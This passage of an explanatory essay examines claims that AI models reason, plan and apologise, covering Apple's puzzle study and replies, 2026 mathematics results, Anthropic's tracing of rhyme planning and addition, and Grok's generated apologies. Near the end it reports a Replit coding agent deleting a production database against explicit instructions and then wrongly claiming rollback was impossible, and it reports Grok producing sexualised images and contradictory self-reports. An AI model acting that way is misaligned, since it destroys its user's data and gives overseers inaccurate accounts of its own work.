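The researchers chose puzzles because models may have been trained on the questions in published mathematics tests. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower, perhaps because their training data included some of the 2024 questions. The researchers could also make the puzzles gradually harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and check every move with a simulator.

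| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping, never backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n talent agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
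| Blocks World | Restack n blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The formula for Tower of Hanoi follows from its solution. To move ten disks to the third peg, a player moves the top nine to the second peg, moves the largest disk to the third, then moves the nine onto it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes one move, so five take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

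Apple's team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, a related model that answers directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made about 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had to list every move without running a program, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without intermediate text did at least as well as the others and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the intermediate text helped. On the largest, every model scored close to zero. With thinking on, Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but began to fail at eight. R1 solved it with eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models did worse on River Crossing, where most failed at three pairs, sometimes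 as early as the fourth of the 11 moves.

At first, the intermediate text got longer as the puzzles got larger. It began to shrink near the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues call this a decline in "reasoning effort", which makes it sound as if the model stopped trying. They measured this effort by counting tokens, and the count alone doesn't explain why the text ended sooner.

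In another test, the researchers put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The model failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This surprised the researchers, since working out a solution should take more computation than carrying one out. But Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model that can already produce the algorithm gains little from being given it. The researchers answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied there tries each legal move and backs up at dead ends. Following it still takes a lot of searching, so this second result is weaker evidence that models can't follow a fixed procedure.

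### How "collapse" became "cannot reason"

MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) said that the models rely on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning capabilities". 9to5Mac treated it as common knowledge that ordinary language models have "no ability to reason", and reported that the newer models' reasoning "quickly falls apart". An essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, appeared in Communications of the ACM as *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. His column in *The Guardian* ran under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can solve the puzzle with three disks, but few children would complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks without a mistake.

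The study concludes that models fail to develop general reasoning abilities "beyond certain complexity thresholds", and it describes the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Its title leaves out the condition about complexity. Marcus's essay is also more careful than its headline, since it says that the models fail to reason "reliably" on problems unlike their training data. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025), a short news item, kept the condition by answering "Sure, up to a point" to the question of whether reasoning models can reason.

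The phrase "pattern matching" raises a separate problem because it describes a mechanism. Apple's team used most of the models through the companies' servers and could not examine their layers. They could identify wrong moves, but they had no measurements of the computation that produced any move, right or wrong.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and short programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blames the design of the tests. Each move takes about 10 tokens in the required format, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. Apple has since removed the sizes above twelve.

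The limit can't explain a failure at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen argues that models stop early on purpose, and quotes an output that reads "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would explain why some lists break off, but not why others contain illegal moves. In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight disks. A model's stated reason for stopping is also weak evidence of the cause, because such statements are often unfaithful.

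Two later experiments also suggest that output length was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. In most trials they made legal moves back and forth without finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no output reached, and came to the same conclusion about length.

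Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. Apple's original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, but the simulator still counted every attempt as a failure. Apple dropped these cases in its revised version and pointed out that the models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with two-person boats, and with a four-person boat it reliably took 100 pairs across.

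There is a simple method for getting a hundred pairs across in a boat with four seats. One pair stays with the boat, takes another pair over, comes back and repeats. No actor is ever without an agent, and it takes 197 crossings. The hardest case in the experiment was five pairs with a boat for three, which has few solutions and no such routine. The number of pieces in a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and a failure at one size doesn't show the general limit of an ability.

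Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Several got it right with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. Apple answers that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so a correct one doesn't show that the model can work through the puzzle. That is a fair point about this program, but it supports the original charge less well, because a model that can write down the rule for any number of disks knows the rule and has trouble applying it several hundred times in a row.

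Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was more relaxed about the study. After skimming it, he saw it as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

### What a flawed list of 1,023 moves can show

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, then its chance of making m correct moves in a row is p to the power m. Lawsen used the same formula for tokens.

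| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

With ten disks, a model that gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right still fails nearly two times in three. Cutting its error rate to one in 10,000 raises its success rate from 36% to 90%. The better model is only more consistent at something it could already do, though someone who saw only the success rates might think it had acquired a new ability.

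The formula also produces a sharp drop that looks like a collapse on a graph, without any sudden change in the model. R1's 18.2% at eight disks corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would solve seven disks 43% of the time and nine disks 3% of the time. It would have about a 43% chance of failing every one of 25 attempts at nine disks.

Apple's data do not fit the simplest version of this explanation. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so errors must depend on the position or the size of the puzzle. When the team ran R1 at temperature zero, it failed at eight disks every time, slightly worse than with the random draw. Most of the errors therefore come from the model's scores, which sometimes rank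 a wrong move highest, rather than from the random draw.

A failed list shows that at least one step went wrong, but by itself it doesn't show which ability, if any, was missing. An accountant who makes one mistake in a thousand additions can still add. To find the cause, researchers can give the model single positions from all over the puzzle and ask for the next move. If it is nearly always right, the full list fails because occasional errors accumulate over many moves. If it is right only on positions near the start of the standard solution, it has probably learned part of that solution rather than the method. Whatever the cause, a 36% success rate is bad for a customer who needs all 1,023 moves.

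A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would produce a flawless list of all 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 attempts. If software rejected each wrong move and asked again, the same model would finish after proposing about 1,033 moves.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Lean, a programming language for proofs, provides this kind of correction in mathematics. It checks that each step follows from the earlier ones and reports an error if one doesn't, so whoever is writing the proof can repair that step. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution, with a proof in Lean, to a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity, a point where the motion breaks down, in finite time.

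The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents ran for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that the Lean check took another 17 hours. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, two million times Apple's limit for one attempt at a puzzle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI began the project only after hearing about his work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge on closely related problems. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was released.

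On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results. Almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts about 4,000 problems posed, so the model had a result for roughly one in eleven. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew three within days. Only 78 were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. One result proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge settled the full hypothesis on November 20, working with Claude models that Anthropic has not released.

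djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the leading AI systems as "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". A few years earlier, as the essay recalls, people were mocking models because they could not multiply reliably.

These results count against the study's suggestion that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fail at eight disks in Apple's tests. They also make "pattern matching" look less like the opposite of reasoning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls those solutions "deeply creative". Recognising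 that a known method fits a new problem is a kind of pattern matching, and Sauer says such recognition is much of what mathematicians do.

### Dean Ball's argument

The Associated Press had just reminded journalists in its style guide that AI systems do not think. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied with an argument based on the Navier–Stokes proof. He wrote that AIs "*clearly* think and understand", and that if a definition of "think" excludes entities that can solve Millennium Problems autonomously, "it is your definition that is flawed" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*).

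This is a normal way to test a definition. If someone defines birds as animals that fly, a penguin shows that the definition needs changing. Ball argues similarly that solving such a problem is among the clearest known examples of thinking, so a definition that excludes the proof is wrong. The argument works well against anyone who says that models don't think in the functional sense. A critic who said in 2025 that models can't think because they fail at puzzles has to accept success at much harder problems as evidence too.

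This argument works less well against a critic who uses "reasoning" to mean something other than success. Chess programs have beaten the world champion since 1997, and many people concluded that winning at chess takes less thinking than they had supposed. Someone could draw the same conclusion about the Navier–Stokes proof. That position has become harder to defend, since it would have to cover hundreds of results in most areas of mathematics, but it isn't contradictory.

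The word "autonomously" also needs some care, because Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. People chose the problem, built the software that connected the agents and paid for the computing. It also isn't obvious whether the "entity" that did the thinking was the model, one agent, or the whole arrangement of 10,000 agents. The proof is evidence about the whole arrangement. The October results are better evidence about one agent, since they came mostly from single agents.

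The model can't have copied its proof from a stored solution, because nobody had solved the problem before. It can't have found the proof by blind trial either, because even 130 billion tokens cover a negligible share of the possible texts. The next-token distributions must have directed the agents towards promising steps almost all the time. How the layers compute those distributions is still unknown, and OpenAI has published little that would help explain it. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the October results came with any account of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these accounts "reasoning traces", but they are compressed summaries.

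The proof gives no evidence about experience, because a Lean checker accepts or rejects a proof in the same way whether or not finding it involved any experience. "Understand", Ball's other verb, is less clear-cut. If it means being able to use an idea correctly in new problems, the results support using the word. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is concerned with people's understanding. He hopes mathematicians will absorb the ideas in all 372 papers and put them to new uses. A proof can be correct long before anyone has done that.

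### A definition that can be tested

Shojaee and colleagues say they wanted to test whether models can "understand problems, explore solution spaces, and execute logical steps". Listing Tower of Hanoi moves mostly tests the execution of steps, and much of the dispute came from treating it as a test of all three abilities. A narrower, functional definition avoids this. Under that definition, a system reasons about a kind of problem if it solves new examples by choosing steps that nobody has laid out for it, and its answer depends on the results of those steps.

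Reasoning in this sense requires that nobody has laid out the steps. That excludes a pocket calculator, which gets new sums right by a procedure its designers built in. Apple's test with the supplied algorithm gave models the steps, so it measured how well they follow instructions, which is useful to know but is not reasoning in this sense.

To check that the examples are new to the model, a researcher can change the rules. In one variant of Tower of Hanoi, disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, so the shortest solution for three disks takes 26 moves instead of seven. A model that could choose its own steps might solve this variant, but one that had memorised the usual solution would break the new rule on its first move, which takes the smallest disk straight from the first peg to the third.

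A researcher can check whether the answer depends on the written steps by editing an intermediate result, as Lanham and colleagues did. If the edited text puts the smallest disk on the second peg, the model's next moves should start from there. But a model can also hold intermediate results in its layers, where editing the text doesn't reach them. The maze models that found correct paths after irrelevant logs would fail this test, but they might pass one that altered their vectors.

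Reports of the result should give the puzzle's size, the model's success rate and any help it had. "Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists the moves for five disks almost every time without tools, and begins to fail at eight" is longer than "AI can't reason", but readers can check it, and a later model can improve on the result. The Navier–Stokes system meets the definition of reasoning about as well as any system could without a full record of its work. The problem was new, nobody had supplied the steps, and Lean confirmed that the conclusion depends on those steps in the finished proof. It is therefore fair to say, in the functional sense, that OpenAI's system of agents reasoned its way to a proof.

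Some critics will reply that a system could meet this definition and understand nothing. Apple's team similarly argues that running a program to solve a puzzle doesn't show comprehension. They cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. But Searle meant his argument to apply to every computer program, so it would count just as much against a model that listed all 1,023 moves without a mistake. No puzzle result could settle whether a system understands, and the functional definition leaves that question open.

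## "Planning": how a model writes a rhyme

A reader can't tell from a good rhyme whether the writer chose it at the start of the line or found it at the last moment. To find out which a language model does, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). In its account for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic summarized the result as "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead".

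The press used the same word. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the researchers had seen Claude "planning ahead", and the headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* said it does so "secretly". In the functional sense, "planning" involves two claims that researchers can test: the model selects an end point early, and that end point shapes the steps leading to it.

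### Finding and changing features

Part of each layer consists of units called neurons, each of which computes a single number. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to find a plan by looking for the neurons that respond to "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate this part of the model. It has 30 million units, called features, and its training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Because each feature responds to so little text, people can often label it by looking at the passages where it is most active. If these mostly contain the word "rabbit", they call it a "rabbit" feature.

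For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the scores of the possible next tokens. They draw these effects as arrows in a diagram and remove the weak ones. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", arrows run from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from there to features that raise the score of "Austin". Other arrows run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model also uses a shortcut.

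Such a diagram describes the imitation and is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers alter the original model's vectors during the computation, suppressing a feature by subtracting its contribution or injecting one by adding it. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and injected "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The changed answer shows that the model uses the information about Texas, while the diagram alone shows only that the information is present.

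### The carrot and the rabbit

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, generating the most likely token at every step, continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing six words that made sense and only at the seventh combining features for the rhyme and the meaning to favour "rabbit". Anthropic says the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan.

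The arrows led back to the line break, which is a token of its own. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They tried the same change at each token of the prompt in turn, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

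The middle of the line also changed. In the original version, the "rabbit" features increased the activity of features that usually precede comparisons, such as "like a", which made "like" more probable. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote words that led up to "habit". This is the stronger evidence for planning, because a model could compute its last word in advance without that word influencing the ones before it.

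To test whether the effect held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself, and the 70% may include a few lines that ended in a related word.

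The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the imitation network may lack the right features, or that the model may not always plan. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter, and they chose the successes for publication, calling them "existence proofs". The method also takes the attention step as given, so it can't explain why a position draws on one earlier vector rather than another. According to Anthropic, people need a few hours to understand one diagram, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

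*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because the company doesn't release the model. The original evidence is still good, because the features were active without any interference, removing them changed the line, and adding others changed it predictably. However, "Claude will plan" suggests that the model plans every time, and the study found signs of planning about half the time.

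### Why one token at a time does not rule this out

A model outputs one token at each step, but the vectors it computes at one position are available to attention at every later position. A "rabbit" feature that is active at the line break can therefore influence "like", then "starving", and finally "rabbit".

Training encourages this arrangement. The penalty for a poor prediction at the end of a line depends on what the model computed earlier in the text, so training also adjusts that earlier computation when this would improve the prediction.

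Sometimes a model has to work out a later token to predict the next one well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If the text should continue with "an accountant" 70% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time, the correct probability for "an" is 70%. The model can only get this right if it takes the noun into account before it predicts the article.

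Hanna and Ameisen tested this with five of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The models planned one word ahead, using features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", to choose the article. When the researchers suppressed these features, the models became less likely to produce "an", and strengthening them where a model had failed often corrected the article.

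The model's computation at the line break made some endings much more likely than others, but the word that ended the line still depended on random draws, so "plan" here does not mean a settled choice of word. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and the researchers sampled 500 completions in each experiment to estimate how often the line ended in each word.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

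Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model answers "36+59" without writing out any steps. The computation splits into two paths. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

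The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens, the method children learn at school. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add through many small changes to its parameters that made correct sums more probable.

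Some details of the traced computation may come from the tool. A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations discusses evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The imitation network may break the helix into pieces that look like entries in an addition table. The review also notes that a diagram shows how a model handled one sum, not how it adds in general. Either way, the computation doesn't match the model's reply, because neither the table nor the helix involves carrying a 1.

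When asked how it did the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method, but the researchers found that it had used a different one. Writing that Claude "explained how it did the sum" is less exact, because it treats the reply as a report of the computation. Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies. This is right if it only means that the reply didn't match the computation, but "unaware" also suggests a mind that might have noticed.

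The same tool therefore supports "plan" and counts against "explain". Asking the model would not have helped in either case. If Claude had said it thought of "rabbit" first, that would have been no better evidence than its statement that it "carried the 1".

### Which other models do this

Joshua Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, told VentureBeat that this kind of planning is "probably happening all over the place". Later studies have given mixed results, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as planning.

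In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line. Features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, and suppressing them earlier didn't change the words before it. Gemma improvised the rhyme, as the Anthropic researchers had expected Claude to do.

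In programming exercises, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one program. One exercise was to sort a list of records by their second entry. The correct code names the list, adds a comma, and then adds an instruction containing the number 1, which stands for the second entry because Python counts from zero. Just before the model produced the comma, a feature for the "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the program failed its test.

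The most favourable result comes from Maar and colleagues, who found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with a billion parameters. They call planning "a universal mechanism". They calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for lines with one rhyme and its vectors for lines with another, then added this difference at the end of the first line. This usually switched the rhyme of the second line. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

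But in most of the models, this worked well only at the last word of the first line, which is a weak test of planning because that word determines the rhyme. Even a model that didn't plan ahead could use the altered vector near the end of the second line and switch to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues got better evidence from another test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line had already been leading to that rhyme.

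Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in couplets. They count something as planning only if an internal target both causes a later word and shapes the words before it. A model may compute "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this isn't planning, because the next word would be "is" anyway. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models adopted the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. The other words of the second line also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. The models usually wrote most of the second line before using the rhyme information from the first. A few short phrases, such as "in the night", were exceptions.

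The two studies may disagree partly because they tested the middle of the line differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, whereas Maar and colleagues did not. The continued push may have hidden some of the influence of the earlier words.

Two other studies tested the line break, where Anthropic had found its effect. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) replaced the vector at that position with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) did the same with a much smaller model, replacing the vectors at every layer at once.

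| Model | Change at the line break | Lines with the new ending | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "rabbit" or "green" feature injected | 70% | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vector from a poem with another rhyme | 63% at the best layer | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | Vector from a poem with another rhyme | Close to zero at every layer | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Vectors from a poem with another rhyme | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change | Jacopin |

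Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In the large Qwen and Llama models, a simple program could predict the coming rhyme word from the vector at the line break, but replacing that vector had almost no effect. The models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about planning that rests only on predicting a future word from a model's vectors.

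Even the result for Gemma 3 27B is weaker than Anthropic's in one respect, because Ma and Rui switched one rhyme for another, and the line break might only be passing on the sound of the first line. Anthropic's researchers injected the word "green" into poems it had nothing to do with, and the model still ended lines with it.

Jacopin also injected individual words at the line break, as Anthropic had done. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" is the injected word and "out" fits the poem's own rhyme. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes Anthropic's result, because he estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of his models. He also notes that Lindsey and colleagues didn't report how strongly they had pushed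 the features, and in his own tests the best strength varied by a factor of 25.

Poems may be a special case, because it helps to think of the ending first when writing one. Ma and Rui also tried to predict future tokens from a model's vectors in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, their predictions were no better than guesses based on how common each word is. This counts against Batson's remark as it applies to exact words, though a model could still prepare a topic or the shape of a sentence in advance. None of these studies covers the largest commercial models of 2026, but Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, so it may well be more common there.

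### Lists of steps and projects that last for days

People also say that a model plans when it writes out a list of steps. A coding agent may begin with "find the error, write a test, fix the code". Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, and they call planning inside the model's layers implicit planning. A list is easier to study because anyone can read it, compare it with what the agent does next, or change a step and see whether the agent follows the change. But the list may have little influence on what the agent does, and a list the agent ignores is a plan only in a weak sense.

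Pursuing an aim for days works differently. The agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof ran for about 88 hours, and they kept to their aim because software repeatedly put the task and earlier results back into the context. A feature like "rabbit" could not have kept them on task for that long. We can therefore infer very little about how a model would behave over a week from evidence that it targets a word seven places ahead, and a successful week-long project is not evidence of hidden targets in the layers.

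The word "secretly" in the headline obscures this difference. Claude did not conceal its rhyme from anyone, since users cannot see anything that happens in the layers, including the addition. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong hidden planning could work towards an unwanted goal without writing anything that a monitor could read, but they found little complex planning of any kind in the Qwen3 models.

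TIME put quotation marks around "thinking" in its report but not around "planning", which fits the evidence quite well. "Claude planned the rhyme" is a fair description of the carrot couplet in the functional sense, but the overall finding needs more qualification. In about half of the poems the researchers examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for a possible last word before it began the line. When they injected a different word in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

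## "Apologising": chatbot output reported as a statement

Nobody outside the laboratory relied on Claude's false description of carrying a 1. In early January 2026, however, several news organisations relied on similar text from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. They reported that Grok had apologised for producing sexualised images of children and was fixing the fault. Grok had produced the apology only because a user asked for one, and xAI had not apologised.

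### What users asked for and what Grok produced

Anyone on X can prompt Grok by tagging its account in a post, and the account replies in public. On December 24, 2025, xAI began letting all users edit pictures this way, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that a woman from South Carolina filed against the company. Users soon had Grok undress women in photographs other people had posted. On December 28, Grok posted a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing.

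The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) reports that a user asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, then asked about the legal consequences of such a picture, and then asked for the apology. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) quotes the user's request to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok's reply gave the date, the estimated ages and a possible breach of American law. The ages and the law had already come up in the thread, so the model could take them from its context. The reply also stated that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues", which only xAI could confirm.

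Other users then made different requests. The Daily Beast recorded two further replies, and *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes one that the South Carolina woman says she received.

| Request | Grok's output |
|---|---|
| A "heartfelt apology note" | Deep regret over "a failure in safeguards" |
| A "defiant non-apology" | "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off" |
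| The apology in the style of Jar Jar Binks, a comic *Star Wars* character | "Meesa so sorry, community!" |
| Whether it had produced such pictures of minors (January 1) | There were "isolated cases", and improvements were under way |
| Not reported (January 2) | "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis" |
| A complaint from the woman whose photograph it had altered | A denial that it had made the picture or could make pictures at all, with an apology |

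xAI may have changed the model or its instructions between some of these posts, but the requests alone can explain why one user got remorse and another got defiance. The request is part of the context, so asking for an apology makes words of regret very probable, and asking for a refusal makes them improbable.

Because of the random draw, the same question can produce opposite statements. Suppose someone asks whether Grok made a certain picture, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. Two people who ask will get contradictory answers 48% of the time. Either answer may then continue with fluent reasons supporting it.

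### How the press quoted it, and what xAI said

Parker Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) compares several headlines, including *Newsweek*'s "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". *The Hill* mentioned that a user had asked for the apology in the text of its article, but not in the headline, "Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls". *The Daily Beast*'s headline attributed the admission to X itself.

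Reuters based its story on other posts. The story, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026), quoted Grok's output, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", without giving the request that led to it. The word "we" makes this read like a company statement. Four days later, according to a *Wired* count that Techdirt quotes, Grok's account took under five minutes to publish at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or partly undressed. Reuters later changed its headline.

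xAI answered Reuters with an email that read "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked the company whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the post, and received the same reply. That weekend X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it, which placed the responsibility on users. On January 14 Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, "Literally zero", as Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026) reported. The same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company announced measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

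"Isolated cases" turned out to be a poor description. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, and reported an estimate of about 23,000 such images of children. Grok made many of these after the post, so the comparison is rough, but a reporter could not have learned the scale of the problem by asking the chatbot.

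Reporters had some excuse for confusion. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, its account posted an apology for "horrific behavior". *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) described the apology as what appeared to be an official statement from xAI. The same account therefore seems to carry both company statements and generated replies, and readers can't tell from its name which they are looking at.

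### The coding agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. When Lemkin pressed the agent, its output included the claims that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", as Tom's Hardware reported. The output also included the claim that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version.

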